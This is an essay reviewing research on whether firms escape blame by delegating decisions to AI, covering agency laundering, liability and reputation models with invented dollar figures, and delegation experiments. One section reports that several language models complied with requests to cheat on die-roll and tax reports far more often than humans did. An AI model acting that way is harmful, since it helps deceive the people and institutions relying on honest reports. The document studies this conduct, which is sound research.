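Suppose a vendor hid a defect in the tool it sold. Sparrow argues that when makers disclose a weapon's limits, responsibility passes to those who use it anyway. By the same reasoning, much of the responsibility stays with a vendor who conceals them. A firm that says "the vendor deceived us" is not scapegoating, because the vendor is culpable. But the excuse covers only what the firm could not reasonably have discovered. The firm is probably blameless if the defect was deep in the code and appeared once in a million cases. But if the defect was that the tool gave women fewer stars, the firm could have found that out from its own records. The excuse also no longer holds once the firm learns of the defect.

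The third firm chose an opaque tool because it was opaque. It truthfully says that it cannot explain its decisions, but it chose that ignorance deliberately, which makes it more blameworthy, like a captain who got drunk on purpose before sailing. A firm that chose the same tool because it was the most accurate is less blameworthy, although it still had to test the results.

Outsiders will struggle to prove which motive a firm had, so it helps that the definition of agency laundering doesn't require a bad one. Rubel and colleagues apply it to the school district in Houston, Texas, which used a company's secret formula to judge teachers by their pupils' test results. In the first three years, the district removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers whom the formula rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct mistakes, on the grounds that changing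 one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of everyone, which might alter other teachers' scores. Nothing in this account suggests that the district wanted a secret formula. In their view, it laundered its agency by telling teachers they were ineffective on the basis of a formula that was a poor guide to their effectiveness.

### Whether blaming an AI is always a mistake

Anyone worried about scapegoating will want people to stop blaming the AI and look for the humans behind it. On this view, a deployer should correct customers who blame its software and point them to the managers who chose it.

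In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) think that blaming an AI can make sense even if the AI doesn't deserve it. Blame can't give current systems what they deserve, because they probably cannot suffer, and Altehenger and Menges reject retribution as a goal anyway. Blame might change an AI's behaviour if engineers build systems that learn from it. Its other purposes depend less on the target. People condemn slaveholders who died long ago, partly to work out among themselves how to behave. Pedestrians who blame a self-driving car for putting speed before safety can likewise protest at how it treats them, show other people what they stand for and decide not to rely on it again.

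One worry is that blaming the AI lets the company off too easily. Altehenger and Menges call this worry valid and give three replies. First, they claim only that there is some reason to blame the AI, and the risk of distracting from the real culprit can outweigh that reason. Second, sometimes there is no other culprit. Third, blaming the AI is sometimes worthwhile despite the distraction, for example when a bystander wants to show a victim immediate support and nobody from the company is present.

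The last reply works best in the first few minutes, before people know which company put the car on the road. Once they know, they can direct the same protest and show of solidarity at the company, which can respond. Blaming the car as well does more harm if it reduces how much people blame the company. Blaming one party did reduce blame for another in Meier and colleagues' experiments, but not in the bank-theft story with the reckless developer.

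In a separate paper, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that an AI can be blameworthy in the limited sense that its behaviour can reveal the quality of its will. Even if they are right, the AI's guilt would not excuse the deployer, just as an employee's guilt does not excuse a manager who ignored warnings.

Killoran and Park deny that an AI can be responsible, but they don't want institutions to dismiss the public's blame as irrational. They treat it as evidence of what went wrong and sort it into three kinds. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the hiring firm.

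| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | Failure it points to | What the hiring firm should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | Too little transparency | What it tells applicants about the ratings |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | Too much authority given to the system | Whether recruiters can really overrule the tool |
| Condemnation | "the AI is unethical" | A breach of shared norms | Whether it should use the tool this way at all |

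On this view, an angry complaint about "the algorithm" gives a deployer a reason to investigate, not just a publicity problem to manage. The suggestion is useful, but Killoran and Park make it in an opinion article and do not test whether each kind of complaint points to the matching failure. A firm that sorts its own complaints also has an incentive to attribute them to ignorance, which it can address with a leaflet, rather than condemnation, which might force it to give up the tool. If people are less outraged when software discriminates, the signal from complaints will be weakest for some of the failures that most need attention, so a firm that hears few complaints about bias still has to check the ratings.

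### Questions for a firm that says its system failed

"The system failed" can be an honest report or an evasion. The answers to a few questions usually show which.

- Could the firm have found the fault with a check it could afford, and did it run one?
- When did the firm learn of the fault, and what did it do that week? An excuse based on ignorance doesn't cover anything the firm did afterwards.
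- Who chose the tool, set the cut-off and decided how closely to watch it, and will the firm give their reasons? A firm that discusses only the software has not yet accounted for its own part.
- Did the firm vouch for the tool before it failed? If it told applicants that the ratings were fair, it can't easily plead later that nobody could have known how the tool would behave.
- Can the people affected see why they were rejected and get a mistake corrected?
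- If the firm has promised to fix the problem, why didn't it do so earlier? In 2017, reporters found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater". Facebook said that it had never intended or anticipated such use, and promised to act. As Rubel and colleagues point out, the promise itself showed that the problem was within Facebook's control.

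## How a discount in blame changes a firm's choices

A firm that expects less blame for a harm has less reason to prevent it, provided that blame hurts the firm. The third premise is that expected sanctions shape what deployers do. Anger can cost a firm money. Bigman and colleagues cite earlier research in which discrimination demotivated a company's employees, increased staff turnover and led the public to boycott it. The model below only illustrates how much a blame discount might matter, and its dollar figures are all invented.

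### The expected sanction

Let *p* be the chance that, over a year, the firm's hiring process does harm that becomes public. *L* is the legal cost of that harm, *R* is the reputational cost if a person made the decisions, and *d* is the blame discount if an AI made them. Then

expected sanction = *p*(*L* + (1 − *d*)*R*)

The discount, *d*, is zero when a person decides. It reduces only *R*, because courts follow rules that can differ from public feeling. Limiting it to *R* may be too cautious, since the men in Bigman's lawsuit study also thought the firm was less liable when an algorithm had screened the applicants.

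A firm that cares only about money will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the sanctions it prevents. An article in Lawfare applies this reasoning to companies launching AI agents, but notes that they often weigh ethics and reputation too. The formula includes reputation but leaves out ethics.

### Whether to buy an audit

Suppose *L* is $0.5 million, *R* is $10 million and *d* is 9%, the drop in condemnation that Bigman and colleagues found when an algorithm rather than a specialist had marked women down. An audit costing $400,000 would cut *p* from 5% to 1%. The audit saves the firm

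- 4% × ($0.5m + $10m) = $420,000 if a person rates the applicants
- 4% × ($0.5m + $9.1m) = $384,000 if an AI does.

The firm buys the audit for the person but skips it for the AI, so the discount alone makes a public harm five times as likely. This happens only because the audit's price is between $384,000 and $420,000. The firm would buy a $300,000 audit in both cases and would skip a $500,000 audit in both. A 9% discount therefore changes few decisions, but it can have a large effect when it does.

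The law could make up for the discount, but only with a large increase in *L*. The audit breaks even for the AI when *L* reaches $0.9 million, 80% more than before. Restoring the full $420,000 incentive requires an *L* of $1.4 million, almost three times the original figure. Most of the sanction here is reputational, so offsetting a percentage cut in *R* takes a larger percentage increase in *L*.

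Whether the firm *should* buy the audit depends on the harm to applicants, which the formula leaves out. If a scandal would do them $20 million of harm, the audit prevents $800,000 of expected harm for $400,000, so it is well worth buying. If the harm would be $5 million, the audit prevents $200,000 of expected harm at twice that cost, so the discount stops a wasteful purchase. Weaker sanctions lead to too little care only if the original sanctions were not already too strong.

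The size of the discount is also uncertain. Outrage at the discriminatory acts was about 16% lower for the algorithm than for a person, which would reduce the audit's value to $356,000. But outrage at the firm was about 7% higher when it used the algorithm. If that difference was real, the audit would be worth $448,000 and the firm would take more care with an AI than with a person.

All these percentages come from survey ratings, so participants who agree 9% less strongly that a company deserves blame will not necessarily spend 9% more there. Customers either leave or stay, and perhaps only the angriest leave. If so, a small fall in average anger could keep many customers or almost none, depending on how many were close to leaving.

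### Whether to use the AI at all

Suppose a firm is choosing between a recruiter and a screening tool, each with a 5% chance of causing a public harm. The blame discount saves the firm an expected $45,000 (5% × 9% × $10 million) if it chooses the tool.

However, some people object to a firm's use of AI before anything has gone wrong, as participants did in Bigman's third study. Assume that these objections cost the firm $30,000. The firm also gets less praise for good results. If it has a 20% chance of a result that would earn $1 million in goodwill for a firm using a human recruiter, an 18% credit discount costs it $36,000 on average. Overall, the tool leaves the firm's reputation $21,000 worse off, so a blame discount alone doesn't necessarily favour AI. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

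| Changed assumption | Blame avoided | Criticism for using AI | Praise lost | Net effect of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | −$21,000 |
| 1% chance of public harm | $9,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | −$57,000 |
| 10% chance of public harm | $90,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | +$24,000 |
| Blame discount of 16% | $80,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | +$14,000 |
| Nobody objects to AI as such | $45,000 | $0 | $36,000 | +$9,000 |
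| 5% chance of a praised result | $45,000 | $30,000 | $9,000 | +$6,000 |

With the other figures unchanged, the AI starts to pay off once the chance of a public harm exceeds about 7.3%. The discount is therefore worth most to the firms most likely to cause a scandal, which is worrying even if the sums are small. Firms with safe processes gain less from it because they have little blame to avoid and more praise to lose.

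The $30,000 should cover only criticism the firm faces when there is no scandal, because the 9% discount probably already accounts for people's dislike of algorithms once harm becomes public.

These sums will rarely change whether a firm automates. If the tool saves $300,000 in wages, a $21,000 loss of reputation hardly matters. A difference in safety could matter more. With the original figures, a tool with a 4.8% chance of public harm would give the firm the same balance of sanctions and praise as a recruiter with a 5% chance.

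The two decisions also affect each other. A firm with a recruiter would buy the $400,000 audit and still face $105,000 in expected sanctions, a total of $505,000. With an unaudited tool, it would face $480,000. The discount is worth only $25,000 to the firm, but the public bears a 5% risk instead of 1%. The cynical firm would not automate to gain that $25,000, because criticism and lost praise outweigh it. But a firm that automates to save wages would still skip the audit afterwards. In this example, weaker blame reduces care more than it encourages automation.

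### Firms that cannot pay

Economists have long studied other reasons why a wrongdoer might expect to pay less than the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the damages they might owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose.

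In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care and *ℓ* the loss. A risk-neutral injurer with assets *y* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. If *y* is less than *ℓ*, the injurer takes too little care, and below some level of assets takes none. The injurer may also take up an activity that does more harm than good. Shavell's example is an electric utility that has only a hundred million to lose and so builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

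A blame discount works in the same way, since the firm responds to a cost smaller than the harm. But the discount may have no effect on a firm with few assets. Suppose the hiring firm is worth only $9 million. A scandal that would cost $10.5 million with a recruiter or $9.6 million with an AI would ruin the firm either way, so the audit is worth 4% of $9 million, or $360,000, in both cases. The discount matters only to firms that can survive the scandal. Raising *L* doesn't help with the other firms, because they cannot pay the extra amount.

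The firm's choice can still depend on the form of liability. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the $9 million firm skips the $400,000 audit. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If the audit counted as proper care, it would remove the firm's entire 5% risk of a ruinous judgment. Removing that risk would be worth $450,000 to the firm, so it would buy the audit. Shavell accordingly finds the problem less severe under negligence.

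Insurance could also help, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward damages they would never have had to pay. Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay the expected cost of its activity in advance. It leads the firm to take more care if the insurer can check what the firm does and set the premium accordingly, but the firm may take less care if the insurer can't. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of the problem and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves outcomes.

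Small AI companies seem especially likely to have this problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, because many providers are young companies with limited funds. Such a company may also have less reputation to lose, so both parts of its expected sanction would be small.

### Harm that nobody discovers

Other wrongdoers can pay but never have to, because nobody brings them to court. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish these "disappearing defendants" from wrongdoers who cannot pay. They explain that both groups expect to bear less than the full cost of what they do, and so might take less care.

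In the hiring example, *p* is the chance of doing harm multiplied by the chance that anyone finds out. Suppose the process has a 50% chance of serious bias and outsiders, such as reporters and regulators, discover one case in ten, so *p* is the original 5%. The blame discount then reduces the expected sanction by as much as a fall in the discovery rate from 10% to about 9.1%. If outsiders discovered one case in twenty, the expected sanction would halve. Whether AI makes harm easier or harder to discover may therefore matter much more than how angry people are once they know.

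A hiring tool could make bias harder or easier to detect. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the tool is biased. But software can keep a record of every rating, and an outsider with access can test it on thousands of invented applications, which nobody could do to a recruiter. Even with good evidence, victims may find a lawsuit too expensive. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* attributes systematic underenforcement to the cost of proving liability, and adds that providers often limit their liability by contract.

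A firm can also lower *p* by hiding harm instead of preventing it. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026), the developer of a medical AI designs both the AI's recommendations and the record that courts will later rely on. A firm that fears sanctions might spend its money on making that record more flattering, so harsher sanctions do not always lead to more care.

### When several parties share the sanction

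Blame dilution could weaken a firm's incentives far more than a 9% discount in blame would. Suppose the hiring firm and the software vendor split the $9.6 million sanction for an AI scandal equally, and either could buy an audit for $300,000. The audit would reduce their combined expected sanction by $384,000, or $192,000 each. Neither would buy it alone, although both would gain by sharing the cost.

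The vendor and the recruiter could agree to share an audit, since an audit is easy to verify. Agreement is harder when neither can see how carefully the other works, such as how thoughtfully the vendor chooses its training data or how attentively the recruiter reads the ratings. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this as free riding. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out a formal version in which outsiders see only the team's total output and the members' shares must add up to that total, so no member receives the full benefit of their extra effort.

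Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider so that the parties' shares no longer have to add up to the total loss. If the firm and the vendor each faced the full $9.6 million, each would value the audit at $384,000 and have reason to buy it. Together they would pay $19.2 million after a scandal, so the extra $9.6 million would have to go to someone else, such as the state.

Public blame may already work like this, since blaming the reckless developer in the bank-theft story did not reduce the blame given to anyone else. If customers behave the same way, a firm's reputation suffers just as much when a vendor is also at fault. Damages, however, normally have to add up to the loss, because the victim can recover it only once. Sharing responsibility may therefore weaken legal incentives more than reputational ones.

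A firm can also try to reduce its share of the blame by controlling its AI less. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if an AI's autonomy excused the people behind it, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. The same danger applies to reputation, since the man in the bank-theft story got much less blame for giving a vague instruction than for ordering the crime. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk, which would remove the incentive to exert less control.

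### Why the discount may shrink or reverse

The formula uses the same *R* for a person and an AI, apart from the discount. In practice *R* probably differs, because a recruiter might discriminate against hundreds of applicants and an algorithm against many thousands. Bigman and colleagues give this difference in scale as a reason why an algorithm could cause *more* outrage, although their experiments held the conduct constant. A scandal has to do only about 10% more damage to the firm with an AI to cancel a 9% discount, and using one tool across a whole company could easily have that effect. It may also make the bias easier to notice, since a single tool repeats the same bias while recruiters' prejudices vary.

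Repeated failures should count against the firm too, because after the first scandal it can hardly claim that the next was unforeseeable. Suppose a first AI scandal gets 9% less condemnation than a recruiter's would, but a repeat gets 20% more. If one scandal in three is a repeat, AI scandals get slightly more condemnation on average than recruiters' scandals would. The 20% is a guess, because the hiring experiments described only one discovery of bias per company.

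As the public learns more about biased hiring tools, it could blame the firms that use them more or less. People may come to expect every employer to test for bias, and blame those that don't. But people judge common practices less harshly than unusual ones. Bigman and colleagues note that the novelty of hiring by algorithm might add to outrage, so some of that outrage should fade as the practice spreads. The effect probably depends on whether people learn that such tools are common or that their failures are preventable.

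Adding a human to the process will not necessarily help the firm either. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI share responsibility for a decision, people shift responsibility towards the person. When a recruiter works with an AI tool, that person is the firm's own employee.

### Models of AI and liability

Several recent papers model these choices in more detail. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) is the closest to the formula, and it separates legal costs from damage to reputation. In its model, an expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that might harm somebody else. An AI recommends one, but the recommendation may be a hallucination, which is based on false information and right only by chance. The expert can pay to check it. If the developer is liable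 for harm from bad recommendations, an expert who follows the AI avoids the legal costs but still suffers the damage to reputation.

One of the graphs in the 2025 version by De Chiara and colleagues uses a gain of 4 from the risky option, a 30% chance that it does harm, a legal cost of 20 and reputational damage of 4. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Suppose the AI hallucinates half the time and has just recommended the risky option. Their formulas give the expert these expected payoffs, before the price of the AI:

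| Who is liable | Follow the AI without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Developer | 3.50 | 2.37 |

The expert checks when personally liable. If the developer is liable instead, the expert checks only if the reputational damage exceeds about 15.3. At 16 the expert checks, but a 9% discount would reduce the damage to about 14.6 and the expert would stop. As with the audit, a small discount changes behaviour only when the damage is near the threshold.

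Strong reputational concerns can also make experts too cautious. De Chiara and colleagues find cases where an expert who isn't liable avoids the AI because they know they wouldn't check it and fear the damage to their reputation if it were wrong. If the expert is liable instead of the developer, and buyers cannot see how accurate the AI is, the developer has no reason to improve it. If neither is liable, the developer still has no reason to improve the AI and only reputation restrains the expert, so a blame discount would do the most damage in that case.

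Some kinds of care, unlike an audit, can be bought in any amount. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), firms that use a language model choose how much extra safety training to buy for it. The amount a firm wants is proportional to *b*^(1/(1+*β*)), where *b* is the cost of having an imperfectly trained model and *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If *β* is 1, this is the square root of *b*, so cutting *b* by 9% reduces the desired training by just under 5%. For any positive *β*, the reduction is smaller than 9%. Tsoy's model covers routine errors but not catastrophes, but it suggests that a modest discount usually produces a modest loss of care.

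Tsoy also finds that competition between these firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit.

Firms may also misjudge the risk. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find that making the user fully liable works best when users know how accurate an AI is. If users trust it too much, they put too little effort into their own judgement, and the manufacturer can exploit their mistake. It can then be better for the user and the manufacturer to share liability. In the hiring example, a firm that thought its tool had a 3% chance of causing a scandal, when the true figure was 5%, would value the audit at $192,000 instead of $384,000, which reduces its care far more than the blame discount does.

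A lower sanction can even reduce the use of AI. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models doctors who are liable if they choose the wrong treatment by following an algorithm that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. As this liability rises from a low level, doctors use the algorithm less for those patients. At higher levels, the liability leads the developer to make the algorithm more accurate for them, and doctors use it more again. If a blame discount reduced a strong sanction to a moderate one, the developer could lose its reason to fix the algorithm while doctors still had reason to avoid it.

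## Experiments on delegating to machines to escape blame

Weaker blame can draw firms towards AI only if managers expect it and act on that expectation, which is the fourth premise. Few managers would admit to this motive, so researchers mostly look for it in games where players can delegate an unkind or dishonest choice to someone or something else.

Delegating can protect a person in two ways. It can help them escape punishment, so that other people take less of their money or think less badly of them. A manager who expects rejected applicants to blame the software, for example, may use it for this reason. Delegating can also protect the person's self-image, so that they feel less guilty and can still believe they are decent, even if nobody else learns what happened. This is how software helps a manager who hates choosing whom to reject and is relieved not to have to.

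Managers may delegate decisions to AI to escape punishment or to protect their self-image, but only the first motive depends on the public blaming firms less for what AI does. Managers who care mostly about their self-image might hand decisions to AI even when the public blames the firm in full. An experiment needs a participant who can punish others to test whether people delegate to escape punishment.

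### Delegating to another person

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four: a dictator, a deputy and two receivers. The dictator could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and deputy and 1 for each receiver. In some versions, the dictator could make the deputy choose instead, and the deputy could not refuse. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, or about $2.40.

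When the dictator chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from the dictator and 0.75 from the deputy. When the deputy chose it, they took 1.31 from the dictator and 3.96 from the deputy. Delegating therefore cut the dictator's punishment for an unfair split by about 69%, even though the dictator could have guaranteed a fair one.

Dictators seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when receivers could. The rules were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that people delegate to escape punishment. Dictators who delegated could also expect more points after punishment (5.93) than those who chose fairly (4.80) or unfairly (4.73). When other students played ten rounds, the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish delegation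 more.

Delegation did little harm to the receivers in this game, though. When punishment was allowed, 38% of groups ended up with the unfair split if dictators had to decide themselves, compared with 39% if they could delegate. The rates were similar because most deputies chose the fair split.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) describes experiments in which players repeatedly either shared money with a recipient or hired an agent to decide how much to share. Recipients got significantly less from agents, and in many cases almost nothing. Players could drop generous agents and hire others, while the dictators in Zurich had to accept whichever deputy they got. A firm can choose among hiring tools, so it is more like these players than the Zurich dictators. The recipients had no way to punish anyone, so the result has more to do with self-image than with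 punishment.

Delegation seems to tempt mainly people who would otherwise behave well. In *Who delegates?*, Gawn and Innes (2019) compared two games. In one, players could get a selfish outcome only by choosing it themselves, while in the other they could also leave it to a delegate. Almost everyone who delegated would otherwise have been generous, so selfish outcomes became more common when delegation was possible. Selfish players tended to prefer choosing directly. If managers are similar, conscientious ones may be more tempted than callous ones to have an AI help with layoffs.

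Blame can shift even to someone with no real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that dictators escaped some punishment by delegating to a person who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Receivers punished this intermediary more than they did when the dictator chose directly. The intermediary's punishment did not rise when they only triggered a random draw, so an intermediary apparently has to make some choice to attract blame.

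An obvious attempt to shift blame can backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair decision. When it was possible to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced it. Spokespersons were more likely than decision makers to express regret instead of arguing that the decision was necessary, and Garofalo and Rott think receivers saw the regret as an attempt to shift blame. A firm that expresses regret about its algorithm may arouse the same suspicion.

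### Delegating to a die

Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version in which dictators could delegate only to a computerised die. Everyone knew it would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. Receivers took 4.64 points from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98 from those whose die chose it. This 36% reduction is about half what dictators got by delegating to a deputy. The deputy had no say in this version, so receivers mostly blamed the dictator and took only 0.68 points from the deputy when the die chose the unfair split.

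Part of the reduction was also deserved, because using the die gave the receivers a 60% chance of an equal split, while a dictator who chose the unfair split gave them none.

In this version, 39% of dictators used the die. Bartling and Fischbacher did not test the die without punishment, so some of these dictators may have used it for another reason, such as indecision.

A screening tool seems to compare applicants, which a die does not, but unlike a human deputy, it has no money or reputation to lose. The results with the die suggest that a machine protects its user from blame less than a human deputy would.

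### When a machine makes the mistake

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 people at a German university solved ten picture puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine if another participant got a bonus. The agent was another participant for about half of them, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

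The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units (€4). Before learning what had happened, this participant set a separate amount for each possible choice and result. The table shows the averages.

| Agent available | Result | Chooser used own work | Chooser delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Success | +20.3 | +20.9 |
| Machine | Success | +23.8 | +27.0 |
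| Person | Failure | +7.3 | +8.3 |
| Machine | Failure | +8.5 | +13.0 |

Participants were generous even after failures. They gave 4.4 units more to a chooser whose machine had failed than to one who had failed personally (p = 0.041). When the chooser had delegated to a person instead, the difference was 1 unit and not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

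The evidence for that contrast is weak. The researchers did not test whether delegating helped more with a machine than with a person, and a rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison. The advantage is also only 44 cents, whereas a dictator in Zurich who got a deputy to choose the unfair split avoided almost 9 francs in punishment.

Choosers did not clearly exploit even this small advantage. When the agent was a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, a gap that could be due to chance. Choosers delegated mainly when they thought they had got many puzzles wrong. The study was too small to show whether people delegate more to machines, since its results are compatible with anything from slightly less delegation to machines than to people to about 26 percentage points more. Choosers also decided only once, so they could not learn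 from experience what delegating would gain them, whereas the students in Zurich, who played ten rounds, may have done so.

Choosers also got at least as much credit for the machine's successes as for their own, unlike the company that got less praise when its algorithm favoured women. Credit for a correct puzzle answer may not depend on good motives in the way that praise for fair hiring does.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found that using a machine made people look worse. In Gogoll and Uhl's *Rage against the machine* (2018), participants could delegate a decision that affected somebody else's money. Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018) summarizes the results: 73% delegated to a person and 27% to a computer that copied how people had behaved in an earlier game. Impartial observers, who could reward or punish the choice, rewarded delegation to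 a person more than delegation to a computer, whatever the outcome.

The judges in Feier's experiment were the people who stood to lose the bonus, while Gogoll and Uhl's judges had nothing at stake. Observers may dislike the use of a machine in itself, as participants did when they first read about Bigman's hiring algorithm, while someone who has just lost a bonus may care more about who made the mistake. Neither experiment shows people rushing to use machines to escape punishment.

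### Feeling less responsible

Kirchkamp and Strobel tested whether sharing a decision with a machine protects people's self-image. In their experiment, dictators could either keep 6 units and give the recipient 1, or give each of them 5. Some dictators decided alone. Others decided with another person or with a computer, and the unequal split then happened only if both partners chose it. The computer chose it as often as people in earlier games had, and participants knew this. Recipients could not punish anyone.

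On a scale from 0 to 100, dictators with a human partner rated themselves 14 points less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone. Those with a computer partner gave almost the same ratings as those with a human one, so sharing a decision with a computer seems to reduce felt responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person. But dictators felt about equally guilty in all three conditions, and selfish choices were not reliably more common with either kind of partner. An earlier version from 2017 had reported a strong effect on felt responsibility.

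Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people are more willing to hand over a decision to an AI than to another person. Across two experiments, 5,639 participants considered two donations. One would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would buy vitamin A for seven children. Participants could choose a donation themselves or delegate the choice to an AI or another participant, depending on their group. The choice did not affect their own pay. In an initial sample of 800, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to the person. In larger samples, representative of Germany and the United States on traits such as age and gender, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to the person.

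Hüholt and Szech think that many participants delegated to be rid of the responsibility. Participants were not avoiding punishment, because nobody could punish them. People delegated to the AI more when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (30% against 26%), but delegated to the person less (16% against 21%). Participants who delegated felt less responsible than those who chose for themselves, and the difference was larger with the AI, but this could be because people who feel little responsibility are more likely to delegate.

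Participants may also have persuaded themselves that the AI was a little better at such decisions when they could use it as an excuse. Those who could delegate to it rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the ratings of AI were the same in both cases.

The students' own explanations suggest a simpler motive, which is trust in the AI's judgement. Judging by Hüholt and Szech's percentages, 13 of the 68 students who delegated to the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. The groups offered each option were the same size, so the wish to shed responsibility was about equally common in both. The AI was more popular because 30 students thought it would make a better decision, while only one thought that about the person. Some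 of the 30 may have been making excuses without realising it, but others probably just trusted the AI.

Such trust may explain why these results differ so much from Gogoll and Uhl's, since AI had become far more capable and familiar in the meantime. The tasks also differed. Both charities were good, so participants could hardly do wrong by delegating.

People may also be quicker to excuse themselves than to excuse others. Hüholt and Szech describe research by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people who had done something wrong together with an AI gave the AI more of the responsibility than they did when judging someone else in the same position. A manager could therefore feel excused because they used a hiring tool and be surprised when the public disagrees.

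### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask a machine to do when they delegate to it. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule saying what to report for each number. Others chose whether to train the machine on accurate reports, reports with occasional cheating, or reports that were always a six. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

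| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine with chosen training data | about 50% |
| Through a machine with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to state the lie ("if the die shows 1, report 6"), whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to earn more. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness lets people cheat without having to see themselves as cheats. The experiment had no punishment stage, so it tests only the self-image explanation. The researchers inferred the motive from behaviour, however, because participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions were inconclusive.

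In the second study, 801 people took part, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half delegated whatever kind of instructions the machine took, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as in the first study. The chance to be vague changed what people asked of the machine but not whether they used it. Similarly, in the invented audit example, weaker blame made the firm less careful with its AI but did little to make the firm automate.

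A manager who tells an AI agent to "fill these vacancies quickly" might benefit in both ways. The manager doesn't have to think about what shortcuts the agent will take. Other people may also be more lenient, as they were towards the man who asked an AI for money without telling it to rob a bank.

These machines took instructions that people would rarely give each other, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 participants write ordinary instructions for both a person and a language model. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating about a quarter of the time, and there was no evidence that they asked the model for more. In another study, participants had to declare their earnings and pay 35% of them to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

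Machines followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. When participants asked for complete cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In the tax game, the four models complied about 60% of the time on average. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two games, even though refusing cost them money.

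Employees who refuse to mislead customers act as a check on the firm, and these models were a much weaker check. A firm that replaced such employees with AI could do more harm even if nobody there had thought about blame. Adding a flat ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions was the most effective way to reduce the models' compliance with dishonest instructions, and a general reminder about honesty was less effective. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

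In another study, participants chose an agent after seeing the agents' past reports, instead of writing instructions. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A firm can do much the same by choosing the pricing tool that has earned its competitors the most, without asking how the tool earned that money.

### Managers and officials

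Most of these participants were students or online recruits playing for small sums. Managers have careers to protect and must justify their decisions to colleagues. This could make blame matter more to them, but it could also make a poor excuse riskier.

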